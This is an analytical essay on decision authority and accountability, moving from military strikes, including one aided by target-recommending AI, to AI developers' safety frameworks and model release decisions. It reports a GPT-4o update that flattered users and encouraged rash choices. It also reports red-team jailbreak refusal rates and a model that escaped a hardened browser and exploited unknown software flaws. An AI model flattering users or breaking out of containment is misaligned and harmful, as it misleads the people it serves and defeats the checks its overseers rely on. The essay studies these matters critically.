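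The Pentagon later closed its review without further punishments, according to Marine Corps Times' *Shanahan closes review of Niger ambush that killed four US soldiers*. By then Perozeni had successfully appealed his reprimand, Painter was still due for promotion, and Moses had not been punished. General Thomas Waldhauser, the head of Africa Command, had told reporters "the responsibility is mine", according to Good Morning America, but he was not among the officers reported to have been reprimanded.

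### The second strike on 2 September 2025

When an order is spoken, outsiders may be unable to establish who made the decision. On 2 September 2025 the US military fired on a boat near Trinidad that it suspected of carrying drugs. Two men survived and clung to the burning wreck. A second strike killed them, bringing the death toll to eleven.

The Washington Post reported that Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defense, gave a spoken order to kill everybody on board, and that the commander of the operation, Admiral Frank Bradley, ordered the second strike to carry out that order. Avaz's *Američki ministar odbrane izdao naredbu*, a Bosnian summary of the Post's report, adds that Bradley reportedly said on a secure call that the survivors were still legitimate targets because they might call other traffickers to collect them and their cargo. The Pentagon's spokesman called the whole story false.

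Hegseth did not deny the second strike. Castanet's *Hegseth cites 'fog of war' in defending follow-on strike* reports that he said he had seen no survivors and "didn't stick around" after the first strike, and that Bradley had "complete authority" and made the right call. President Trump said he didn't know much about it because he relied on Hegseth. The White House said that Hegseth had authorised the strikes and that Bradley had ordered the second one within his authority and the law (Cebu Daily News' *US admiral ordered 2nd strike on alleged drug boat*).

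The officials agree that Bradley ordered the second strike under authority from Hegseth. They differ from the Post's sources on whether Hegseth had already decided that nobody should survive. Both versions could be partly true. If Hegseth said something sweeping before the first missile, Bradley may have understood it as covering survivors while Hegseth thought the decision about survivors was Bradley's. Without a written order, nobody can check which reading the words supported. After Bradley briefed lawmakers behind closed doors in December, Castanet's *Lawmakers hear from Navy admiral who ordered attack* reported that Democrats in Congress had asked for written records of the orders and the full video.

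Turse (2025), in *U.S. Military Killed Boat Strike Survivors for Not Surrendering Correctly*, reported that Bradley consulted his command's top lawyer, Colonel Cara Hamaguchi, before ordering the second strike. Legal advice is only a recommendation, so the decision remained his. The Pentagon's manual on the law of war lists an order to fire on shipwrecked people as an example of a clearly illegal order. Hegseth's defence may therefore shift the legal risk to Bradley, though a superior who knew what his forces were doing could still be liable under the rules on command responsibility.

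The press accounts report no punishment for the strike. About a month after it, Bradley took over US Special Operations Command. In August 2026, a Pentagon report on civilian casualties claimed that the boat strikes had killed no civilians. *Total Whitewash* (Turse, 2026) quotes government officials calling the report "sickening" and a "joke". Even if the Pentagon is right that the two men weren't civilians, the order for the second strike could be illegal, because enemy fighters are also protected once they are shipwrecked and out of the fight.

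### Minab and software that recommends targets

In the cases so far, authority moved between people. Software can complicate this further, because a person may approve a target that a machine found or ranked. The US and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. In the first 24 hours, Palantir's Maven system helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets. One strike hit a school in the town of Minab and killed about 120 children.

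Press accounts citing US officials blame the strike on outdated intelligence, unheeded warnings and overreliance on AI (Newsweek, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, 2026). Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's AI model Claude at the time. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, 2026).

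The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, so there was no official public account of who approved the target, what that person saw, how long they had to decide or whether anyone should be punished. These companies' statements, even if accurate, don't supply this information, because a human can make the final decision and still add very little to it.

A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. If 20 officers had shared the approvals equally and worked without a break, each would have had about 29 minutes per target, which may or may not be enough to check a building against recent photographs. The officers may also have approved many of the targets before the war began, which would have given them far more time but made stale information more likely. Slowing down approvals would help if they were made during those 24 hours, but would do almost nothing if they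 were made before the war. In that case, the remedy is to check each target again just before the strike.

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, does not require a human to approve each use of force, though many people assume that Pentagon rules do. The directive, last reissued in January 2023, requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and attack targets without further intervention once activated. Senior officials must review most such weapons before formal development and again before the military fields them. The directive also requires realistic testing and trained operators.

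The directive also does not cover software that only recommends targets, because it applies to weapon systems, and a planning tool that gives an officer a list of targets is not one. If the same function is built into a weapon, such as a missile launcher that points out possible targets to its operator, the weapon counts as semi-autonomous. It must then allow for human judgement but normally does not need the senior review. An officer using separate software must still obey the laws of war and the military's targeting procedures, but the directive does not specify how much time or evidence an approval needs.

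This leaves the approving officer in a position similar to Kaluza's when Anderson told him the pressure reading was normal. Anderson seemed to have more experience, and Kaluza had no independent way to test his advice on the spot, although, unlike the officer, he could have telephoned Houston.

### When authority can safely move

Authority should sometimes pass to someone other than the person who holds it on paper. *Decision Dynamics in Two High Reliability Military Organizations* reports that on two nuclear-powered aircraft carriers, where a bad decision can be catastrophic, the way the crews made decisions changed often, and men at the lowest levels could make important ones. A sailor who sees a loose tool on the flight deck, for example, can stop aircraft from landing without waiting for an officer.

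BP's supervisors on the Deepwater Horizon did something superficially similar when they deferred to the man who seemed to know most about the negative pressure test. But a carrier's crew rehearse the same operations constantly and soon find out when they are wrong, so they have good evidence of who the experts are. Transocean did not train its staff to run or interpret these tests, and could not establish afterwards whether its crew had enough experience to do so. The others treated Anderson as the expert because he said he had seen the effect many times.

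It also matters whether the power that changes hands is the power to stop or the power to proceed. A junior sailor can safely have the power to stop a landing because a mistaken stop usually just means that the pilot goes round again, but one wrong decision to proceed may be enough for a disaster. Transocean's crew already had the power to stop the work, and a large part of BP's power to approve it also passed to them informally. In Niger, the officer who knew most about the state of the team had neither power once Painter had given the order.

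Stopping can also be risky. A pilot may be short of fuel, or a wanted man may escape while commanders argue. An organisation then has a better reason to let a senior person override an objection, provided that person hears it in full and has to answer for the result. The carrier study lists accountability among the things that shaped the crews' decisions, so someone still answered for decisions made informally.

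The study covered two ships and did not compare them with crews that had serious accidents, so it cannot show that letting authority move made the carriers safe. Their training may have both kept them safe and enabled them to let authority move. Under either explanation, a crew that copied the informality without the training would be at risk.

Deference is also less dangerous when everyone has agreed beforehand what would prove the expert wrong. If Kaluza, Vidrine and Anderson had agreed that the test fails when the pressure on either pipe rises after the crew has brought it to zero, they could have argued about the bladder effect without anyone's rank having to decide the result.

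## Who may approve a model under the companies' own rules

AI companies have written down more about who approves a model than BP had about its pressure test. Since 2023 the largest developers have each published a safety framework that lists the dangerous abilities the company tests for and the safeguards it will add if a model has them. The frameworks usually name who decides whether the model goes ahead. The companies wrote these rules themselves and can amend them, although California and the European Union now require the largest developers to publish a framework. Most frameworks give the final decision to the chief executive or a few senior managers. They differ more in who advises those managers and who, if anyone, can stop them.

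### OpenAI's chief executive and his advisers

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of ability: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research itself. It sets a High and a Critical threshold for each. A model reaches the High threshold for biology, for example, if it meaningfully helps someone with only basic technical training make a known biological weapon. OpenAI may not release a High model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development. OpenAI had not yet defined these, so the framework requires it to halt development of any Critical model until it has.

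OpenAI staff test each new frontier model and report the results. The **Safety Advisory Group**, made up of leaders from different parts of the company, reads the report and judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. If it has, the group also reviews a report on the safeguards and the remaining risk. The group can then recommend deployment, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards inadequate and suggest better ones.

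An appendix gives all final decisions, including the go/no-go decision and the acceptance of residual risk, to "OpenAI Leadership", which means the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. Leadership can also decide without the group's participation, so the group cannot, in OpenAI's word, "filibuster" (block a decision by delaying it). Leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms, decides whether to reappoint them, and picks the chair, who makes any final decision the group needs.

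The group does approve OpenAI's threat models, which describe how a model could cause severe harm, and it makes the final decision when staff can't tell whether the framework covers a model. The second power matters because nobody has to ask for a recommendation on a model outside the framework. The group can use it to bring a doubtful case into the process, but it cannot then stop the model.

The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board can review decisions and demand reports from leadership, and the board may reverse a decision or order a different course. The wording covers any decision, so the board could in principle overturn a "no-go" as well. The appendix doesn't require leadership to wait for the board before a release. If the board reverses a release afterwards, OpenAI can withdraw a hosted model but can't retrieve published weights.

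OpenAI keeps a record of the group's decisions and reasons, and employees can ask for a summary of its recommendation. The company also promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments. If leadership rejects the group's advice, the framework does not require it to explain why in writing or to tell the public.

### Powers outside the main framework

OpenAI has described the committee's powers differently in two documents. In a February 2025 update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) wrote that the committee can delay a release until its safety concerns are resolved. The *Preparedness Framework*, published two months later, mentions only the committee's right to review and to ask for information.

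The committee's strongest power is to require safeguards, up to halting a release, even when OpenAI's own thresholds would allow the model out. This power comes from Delaware's statement of no objection to OpenAI's restructuring. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, whose directors may weigh a public purpose against profit, under the control of the non-profit OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of Delaware and California set conditions before agreeing not to oppose the change. The committee is part of the Foundation's board. Its chair may observe the company's board meetings but may not be a company director.

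The committee can therefore veto a release, although the *Preparedness Framework* gives the impression that it only has a reviewing role. It can use the veto only if it hears about a problem before the release, and its members are part-time directors who rely on staff to tell them.

In May 2026 OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal duties in California and the EU. It covers smaller disasters than the *Preparedness Framework*, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. It also adds harmful manipulation, such as election interference, which OpenAI had left out of the earlier framework.

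The new document makes OpenAI OpCo LLC responsible for compliance in the United States and OpenAI Ireland Limited responsible in the EU. The Irish company's directors must oversee the risks for EU purposes. For details of how OpenAI decides on deployment, the document refers readers to the 2025 appendix, under which the chief executive or a delegate decides. The Irish directors have no stated power to block a model, so they could have to account to European regulators for a release they had no part in approving. NASA's rule on accepting risk tries to prevent this kind of separation between accountability and authority.

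OpenAI may soon replace parts of this. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). It added that OpenAI was working on a framework to codify its practices. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes a required safety review each time a model moves from research to staff use and from staff use to release. The Safety and Security Committee oversees the process. Reviewers "may" take their findings to the Safety Advisory Group, which leaves open who can approve a model for staff use if nobody does.

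### Anthropic's two signatures

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect in July, gives the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on any resulting plans to develop or deploy models. The officer is a member of staff who carries out and interprets the policy, reviews major contracts against it and receives reports of breaches.

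The officer's duties include approving deployment decisions, which suggests that either person can block a model. The policy doesn't specify what happens if they disagree, or who appoints or can remove the officer. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, took the post in October 2024. A co-founder is harder to sideline than an ordinary safety manager, but he also has a large personal interest in the company's success.

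The same two people decided under version 2 of the policy, which Anthropic adopted in October 2024, but the standard they apply has since changed. Version 2 kept an earlier commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, and it required stronger safeguards at particular thresholds of ability. This worked a little like a launch commit criterion, in that the decision was supposed to be "no-go" if a model crossed a threshold and the safeguards weren't ready.

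In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it was increasingly difficult to be confident that a model had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. Version 3 of its policy followed two weeks later. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months explaining whether the benefits of its models justify their risks. Anthropic also separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it will not commit to following the industry recommendations on its own.

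Anthropic's reason is that the danger to the public depends on every developer. If one careful company pauses while others carry on with weak safeguards, the careless ones set the pace of development, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. The argument has some force, but any developer can make it, including one less careful than its rivals.

The policy has a safeguard against overusing marginal risk analysis, Anthropic's term for reasoning that its own models add little to the risk from AI. If Anthropic concludes that AI systems such as its own are imposing a high level of risk on the world, and this reasoning plays a major role in its decision to go ahead, approval from the chief executive and the officer is not enough. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the Risk Report as well. The reasoning is much the same as the excuse that Falk and colleagues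 tested with the mice, that refusing would change nothing because others would do it anyway.

The weak point is the phrase "a major role". Anthropic has not specified who judges whether the comparison with competitors played a major role, and the chief executive and the officer present the case. They could rest it on the model's benefits and mention competitors only in passing, which would leave the decision with them. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes the approval requirement as applying when a decision is partly based on marginal risk. The current text requires approval only when marginal risk plays a major role, and a smaller role obliges Anthropic only to publish more analysis.

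### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic set up the **Long-Term Benefit Trust** as a body outside its management, with trustees who have no financial stake in the company. The trust can appoint a majority of Anthropic's board. According to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*, its members in October 2026 included former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke, national security expert Richard Fontaine and physicist Christopher Stubbs.

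Outside the marginal-risk cases, the Trust does not approve models. The chief executive and the officer tell it their decisions, and Anthropic briefs it regularly. Since version 3.2, from April 2026, the Trust can also ask for an outside review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs its approval for the choice of reviewers. A reviewer must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the people doing the review can't have close personal relationships with anyone there.

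These reviews are most likely to affect later decisions. Anthropic sends the report to the reviewer within a week of giving it to the board and the Trust, then asks for public comments within 30 days. A review that is on schedule could appear about five weeks after the board received the report, and the board does not have to wait for it. Anthropic hopes eventually to have the review finished first. Until then, a reviewer who finds a serious mistake may be criticising a model already in use.

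| | Version 2 (October 2024) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard for going ahead | Adequate safeguards for the model's abilities | A published argument that benefits justify the risks |
| Final decision | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Role of the board and the Trust | Hear the decision | Hear the decision, but must approve it if marginal risk plays a major role |
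| Outside review | Anthropic seeks comments from experts | Full review of some reports, by reviewers the Trust has approved |

Anthropic must commission a full outside review when a report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research, and the public version leaves out information that a safety researcher would need. The officer, the chief executive, the board and the Trust can each find, on their own, that the public version leaves out such information.

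A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic also counts the threshold as met if it sees or expects AI progress at double the normal rate, probably because of automation. Doubling the rate is a demanding test because progress compounds. If a normal year makes training nine times as effective, a year at double the rate would make it 81 times as effective.

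In November 2026 this definition produced an odd result. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic told US financial regulators that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had published a safety document in which it judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met it. Zinner points out that both statements can be true. But the rule on outside review depends on a particular model being highly capable, so on a strict reading Anthropic could have crossed the threshold without having any model that triggers the review.

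The Responsible Scaling Officer's duties include interpreting the policy, so the ambiguity would be resolved by one of the two people whose decisions the review would examine. The Trust could avoid the problem by asking for a review anyway. In October, Anthropic also gave six employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, the kind of access its own risk assessors have. METR has no power to hold back a model, but according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, it can publish its assessments without prior approval, apart from limited redactions.

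Anthropic's staff have some means of challenging a decision. At least 200 of them must see the unredacted Risk Report, which makes it harder for two people to approve a weak one unnoticed. Staff can also report breaches anonymously, and if a complaint concerns the officer, at least one board member must receive it. About once a year, an outside firm checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but doesn't judge whether the decisions were right.

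Anthropic can change its rules fairly easily. The chief executive and the officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust, but does not need the Trust's consent. Anthropic published five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Most of the changes were small, and some strengthened the Trust, but the board could use the same process to remove the Trust's approval rights. The Trust's main protection is its power to appoint most of the board.

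The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, counted approval by the executives, the board and the Trust among the parts of version 3 that matter most. He was unimpressed by the rest, calling it "a plan of action, not a set of commitments." This seems a bit too harsh on the current text, which contains commitments about procedure, such as who must approve a report and who must see it. But it fairly describes the safety standard, because almost any decision is compatible with a requirement to make a good argument.

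### The other developers

Five other large developers published frameworks in 2025, with much less detail about who decides. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework requires a "corporate governance body" to find the safety case adequate before the general release of a model that has reached a dangerous level of ability. Google lists three internal councils that might review the company's response but doesn't specify which one makes the final decision.

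Microsoft's framework is closest to OpenAI's. Staff recommend a deployment and argue that the model's benefits outweigh the residual risk, and the executive officers in charge of AI governance, or their delegates, make the final decision. Amazon sends evaluation results that cross a threshold to the senior vice-president whose team built the model, the chief security officer and the company's lawyers. Senior leadership then approves the safeguards and makes the go/no-go decision. Meta's framework mentions review by senior decision-makers. xAI planned to assign an owner to each major risk.

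| Company | Who recommends | Who decides | Who accepts residual risk | Who can reverse the decision | Who appoints the recommender |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or delegate | Chief executive or delegate | The board; the Safety and Security Committee can halt a release | Chief executive or delegate |
| Anthropic | Staff experts who draft the Risk Report | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; in some cases also the board and the Trust | The same people, by approving the report | Not stated | Not stated |
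| Google DeepMind | Staff who write the safety case | An internal governance body | The same body, by accepting the safety case | Not stated | Not stated |
| Microsoft | Staff who assess the model | Executive officers for AI governance, or delegates | The same officers | Not stated | Not stated |
| Meta | Staff, sometimes with outside experts | Senior decision-makers | Senior decision-makers | Not stated | Not stated |
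| Amazon | Evaluation team | Senior leadership | Senior leadership | Not stated | Not stated |
| xAI | Owners of particular risks | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

The last five rows describe the 2025 texts, which the companies may have revised since. "Not stated" in the column on reversal means that the framework gives no one a specific right to reverse a release. Any board can still overrule or dismiss a chief executive, but directors who wanted to reverse a release would have to work out the procedure during a crisis.

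OpenAI is the only company in the table that openly makes one person responsible for accepting residual risk. Google DeepMind's arrangement is the most exposed to the problem of many hands, because after a bad release an investigator would first have to find out which council approved it and then how its members voted.

### How outsiders rate the rules

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by Stelling, Murray, Campos and colleagues (2025) at the research group SaferAI, is the most detailed assessment. It grades twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment and governance. The governance criteria include whether a company has an owner for each risk, a protocol for go/no-go decisions, people whose job is to challenge management, and a board committee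 that oversees risk.

The overall scores ran from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%. The researchers found that almost no company had set a numerical limit on the risk it would tolerate or specified the level of ability at which it would pause development. Without such limits, whoever makes the go/no-go decision has a lot of discretion, even if the framework clearly names them.

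The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, asked a panel of experts to grade eight companies on a wider range of safety practices for its *AI Safety Index* of December 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI got the best overall grade, a C+, and Meta and xAI got a D. The institute's position makes it a demanding grader, and the grades depend heavily on who is on the panel. Still, even the best frameworks were rated mediocre under two quite different methods.

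Both assessments are older than version 3 of Anthropic's policy and OpenAI's second framework. SaferAI's percentages measure what a company has written, so a company could gain marks by describing a committee that rarely meets. A clear protocol is also not necessarily a safe one. For example, OpenAI's rules clearly allow the chief executive to go ahead without his advisers.

### Whether one executive should decide

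There are good reasons to leave the decision to one person. Some decisions are urgent. For example, staff may discover at night that users have bypassed a model's safeguards, and somebody has to choose between restricting the model and switching it off. OpenAI's rule against filibustering also prevents a group of managers from blocking a release by failing to meet.

A single decider is also easy to hold to account. If the Safety Advisory Group voted on releases, each member could say that the others would have approved the model anyway. The chief executive can't use that excuse under the present rule. NASA requires one person, never a committee, to answer for accepting a risk for the same reason. OpenAI weakens this advantage by letting the chief executive designate someone else to decide. In Bartling and Fischbacher's experiments, people who delegated an unpopular choice escaped most of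 the punishment for it.

At NASA, a single person decides, but that person also needs the technical authorities' agreement when lives are at risk. At OpenAI, the chief executive can release a model even if every adviser objects on record, unless the board or its committee steps in.

Who approves a model matters because the chief executive's interests differ from the public's. Suppose a company is worth $500 billion, and delaying a model would lose it $1 billion in sales. An accident would destroy the company and do another $5,000 billion of damage to everyone else. An executive who considers only the company should release the model if the chance of an accident is below 1 in 500. Counting everyone's losses, the limit would be 1 in 5,500, or 1 in 2,750 if the delay also deprived customers of benefits worth $1 billion. For any risk between 1 in 2,750 and 1 in 500, an honest and rational executive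 acting for shareholders would release the model even though the release would be bad for the public.

The numbers in the example are invented, and chief executives of AI companies often care about more than the share price, which can lead them to accept less risk. Competition can lead them to accept more, because a rival's release can make a delay far more expensive. If a delay in the example lost the company twice as many sales, it would have reason to accept twice the risk, or 1 in 250. California's attorney general alleges something like this in a lawsuit against OpenAI. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, he described a culture that puts growth and fast development ahead of safety. The court has not yet tested that claim.

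An advisory group could correct for the conflict of interest if its members were free to give unwelcome advice. At OpenAI, members serve one-year terms that leadership may decline to renew, so a member who often recommends holding back a model has reason to worry about losing the position. The shuttle programme's safety staff were in a similar position before the Columbia accident.

Leadership also controls the staff who prepare the evidence. In 2026 OpenAI broke up the team that assessed its models for catastrophic risks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*. The article also gives an argument for the change, that a central risk team's warnings can end up filed and forgotten. Spreading risk specialists among the product teams might get their warnings heard earlier, but the specialists would then answer to managers who want to ship.

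Fully independent advisers would know less about the models, and Thompson's overseers had to be well informed as well as independent. According to ITPro, OpenAI has agreed to give METR and three other organisations deep access to its internal models and systems. That access may narrow the gap. Like the reviewers at Anthropic, these organisations can publish criticism but cannot hold back a release.

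Anthropic's requirement of two signatures helps somewhat, because the officer may catch a problem that the chief executive misses. But both read the same Risk Report, written by the same staff, and work for the same company, so their mistakes will overlap, perhaps a great deal. The Trust is better placed to disagree because its members don't depend on the company's profits. Under the current policy, however, the executives need its approval only when their case relies heavily on what competitors are doing.

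A narrower reform would keep one decision-maker but change who controls the advisers. The board's safety committee could appoint the Safety Advisory Group and decide on reappointments. The chief executive could still overrule the group, but would first have to send the group's objection to the committee, which can use its power to halt a model only if it hears of the objection in time. Urgent decisions to restrict a model would not have to wait for this step.

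## How release decisions were made in practice

AI companies' rules specify who may approve a model, but when they describe a particular release, the companies mostly write "we". To learn who objected and who overruled them, outsiders have had to rely on a lawsuit and on journalists. Witnesses under oath risk prosecution if they lie, but those who described OpenAI's early releases were recalling events from about three years earlier, and several had fallen out with Sam Altman, the chief executive. Journalists often can't name their sources. The companies describe their tests in detail in their own posts, but they choose what to include.

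### OpenAI's early disputes

In 2022 and 2023 OpenAI and its main investor, Microsoft, had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review new models before release. Much of what the public knows about it came out in *Musk v. Altman*, tried in Oakland, California, in the spring of 2026. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later started its rival xAI, accused Sam Altman and others of betraying OpenAI's non-profit mission, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026).

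One dispute concerned a test in India. Rosie Campbell, a former member of OpenAI's safety staff, testified that Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT-4 there before the Safety Board had evaluated it. According to *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*, she saw little risk in the model itself but worried about the precedent. A summary of a *New Yorker* investigation, *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, describes the product as an early version of ChatGPT and adds that Altman did not tell OpenAI's directors about the missed review. In both accounts, Microsoft seems to have gone ahead without asking a body it had helped set up, which left the Safety Board no chance to object.

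According to the same summary, Altman assured the directors that safety panels had approved certain GPT-4 features, and the directors later discovered that the panels had not approved them. This claim is based on press reporting.

Sworn testimony describes a similar dispute over a later model. Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer during the dispute, said in a recorded deposition that Altman had told her the legal department had cleared a new model to skip the Safety Board. *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (Dupré, 2026) reports that she answered "no" when asked whether he was telling the truth. She had checked with Jason Kwon, then the company's top lawyer, and found that his account did not match Altman's, according to Exame's *Ex-CTO da OpenAI diz em tribunal que Sam Altman mentiu* (2026). Tasha McCauley, a former director, accused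 Altman of dishonesty about the launch of GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI announced in November 2023. She and Murati were probably describing the same episode.

Murati's testimony about whether the model needed a review doesn't establish that it went without one. Musk's lawyer alleged that the model wasn't reviewed, and asked David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and a paid expert for Musk's side, to assume this was true. Schizer replied that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. Piedmont Exedra explains that he was giving an opinion on facts the lawyer still had to prove.

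Someone who can decide that a rule doesn't apply can bypass everyone the rule gives authority to. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, the Safety Advisory Group decides doubtful cases, so a chief executive's report that lawyers consider a rule inapplicable should no longer be enough to settle the question. But staff who believe the report may see no doubt and so not refer the case to the group.

OpenAI's directors learned of ChatGPT's November 2022 release after it had happened. Helen Toner, a director at the time, testified that she found out from screenshots on Twitter. According to Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge, Toner was not surprised, because she was used to the directors being poorly informed. Another director, Shivon Zilis, said the board had "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication", as quoted in Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI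 trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Zilis works for Musk's company Neuralink and has four children with him, but her account agrees with Toner's on this point.

There was a case for treating the launch as minor, because OpenAI presented ChatGPT as a research preview and developers could already use closely related models. But the directors could not have questioned that judgement before the launch, because nobody had told them a decision was being made.

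The directors did have the power to dismiss Altman, and they used it in November 2023, saying he "was not consistently candid" with them. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a director, testified that he had been thinking about his concerns for about a year before that, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Staff and Microsoft objected, and Altman was back within five days. Even Murati, who had complained about him, had wanted him to stay because she thought the company was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". A board will rarely say no if its only way of doing so puts the whole company at risk.

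Altman attributes much of the criticism to his avoiding conflict too much in OpenAI's early years, according to 莊's *《紐約客》揭露OpenAI奧特曼的「絕地控心術」*, a Chinese summary of the *New Yorker* article. Some people the magazine interviewed dismissed his accusers as rivals who had lost a power struggle. Sue Yoon, a former director, thought he had come to believe his own sales pitches and was not a schemer. At the trial, Campbell, whom Musk's lawyers had called, conceded that OpenAI's approach to safety was probably better than xAI's. The jury sided with OpenAI and Altman, and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). The case was about OpenAI's non-profit mission, so the verdict does not settle who was right about the Safety Board.

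### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and the new version turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered users and agreed with them, sometimes in ways that fed their anger or encouraged rash decisions. OpenAI finished the rollout on 25 April and began reversing it on 28 April. On 2 May it explained this bad release decision in unusual detail in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. There is no detailed account from outside the company.

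Before the launch, the update did well on OpenAI's automated tests and in A/B tests, in which a small share of users get the new version and the company compares their reactions with everyone else's. Some expert testers who tried the model by hand felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but they did not identify sycophancy as the problem, and OpenAI had no test for it. The company launched the update despite the testers' impressions because users seemed to like it, and later called this the wrong decision.

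The favourable numbers were weaker evidence than they looked because users' approval had influenced both the model's training and its review. The update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI thinks this weakened another signal that had limited sycophancy. OpenAI overruled the testers, who gave the only warning that didn't depend on what users liked.

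The testers, like Roger Boisjoly before the Challenger launch, could not quantify their concern and had no veto. OpenAI promised to block future launches over problems with a model's behaviour, even when the evidence is a matter of judgement and the metrics look good. It did not say who had decided to release the update. OpenAI could reverse the update within days because it hosted the model itself.

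### Restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.6

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release. The model had found serious flaws in other companies' software and ways to exploit them. Anthropic worked with security companies to fix the flaws, as thezvi noted in *OpenAI #16*.

The company decided against a public release but gave selected organisations access to the model. The argument for this split is that the same ability helps both attackers and defenders, and restricted access gives defenders a head start. But the company still has to choose the organisations and accept the risk that one of them misuses the model or lets someone steal access to it.

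Anthropic's rules did not require this outcome. Under the policy it had adopted in February, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer could have approved a general release by arguing that its benefits justified the risks. The public doesn't know whether anyone at the company made that argument.

In June 2026 Sam Altman told OpenAI staff that the US government would be "approving access customer by customer" during GPT-5.6's preview period, according to Business Today's *OpenAI's next flagship AI model faces launch delay* (2026). The White House had demanded safety checks. If Altman described the arrangement accurately, the government decided whether each customer got access, but OpenAI would probably have had to answer first if an approved customer had caused harm.

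### How OpenAI cleared GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra, a model it was still developing, might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model reaches this threshold if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. OpenAI had not given any earlier model that rating. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it had reached this conclusion the night before and was pausing internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls.

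In *Path to Astra* (2026), posted on 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the rating and judged the safeguards good enough for release. Two days later it released the model to a limited set of organisations, with paying customers to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI kept the most advanced cybersecurity functions for a small group of testers.

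There was strong evidence that Astra was dangerous. It scored 100% on a benchmark that measures whether a model can turn known flaws into attacks. OpenAI suspected that the benchmark had leaked into the training data, so it built another from 20 newer flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better on it than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and in the process found and used two previously unknown flaws. In an expert-led test, it broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the computer running the browser.

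The evidence that the safeguards were good enough was more mixed. In tests that tried to trick the models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol 59%. If each attempt had an independent chance of success, an attacker who made five would get through about 36% of the time with Astra and 93% with Sol. Astra's safeguards were a large improvement but still far from reliable. OpenAI had other protections, including software to detect misuse and stricter limits on suspicious accounts, but its post gave no figure for how often an attacker would defeat all of them.

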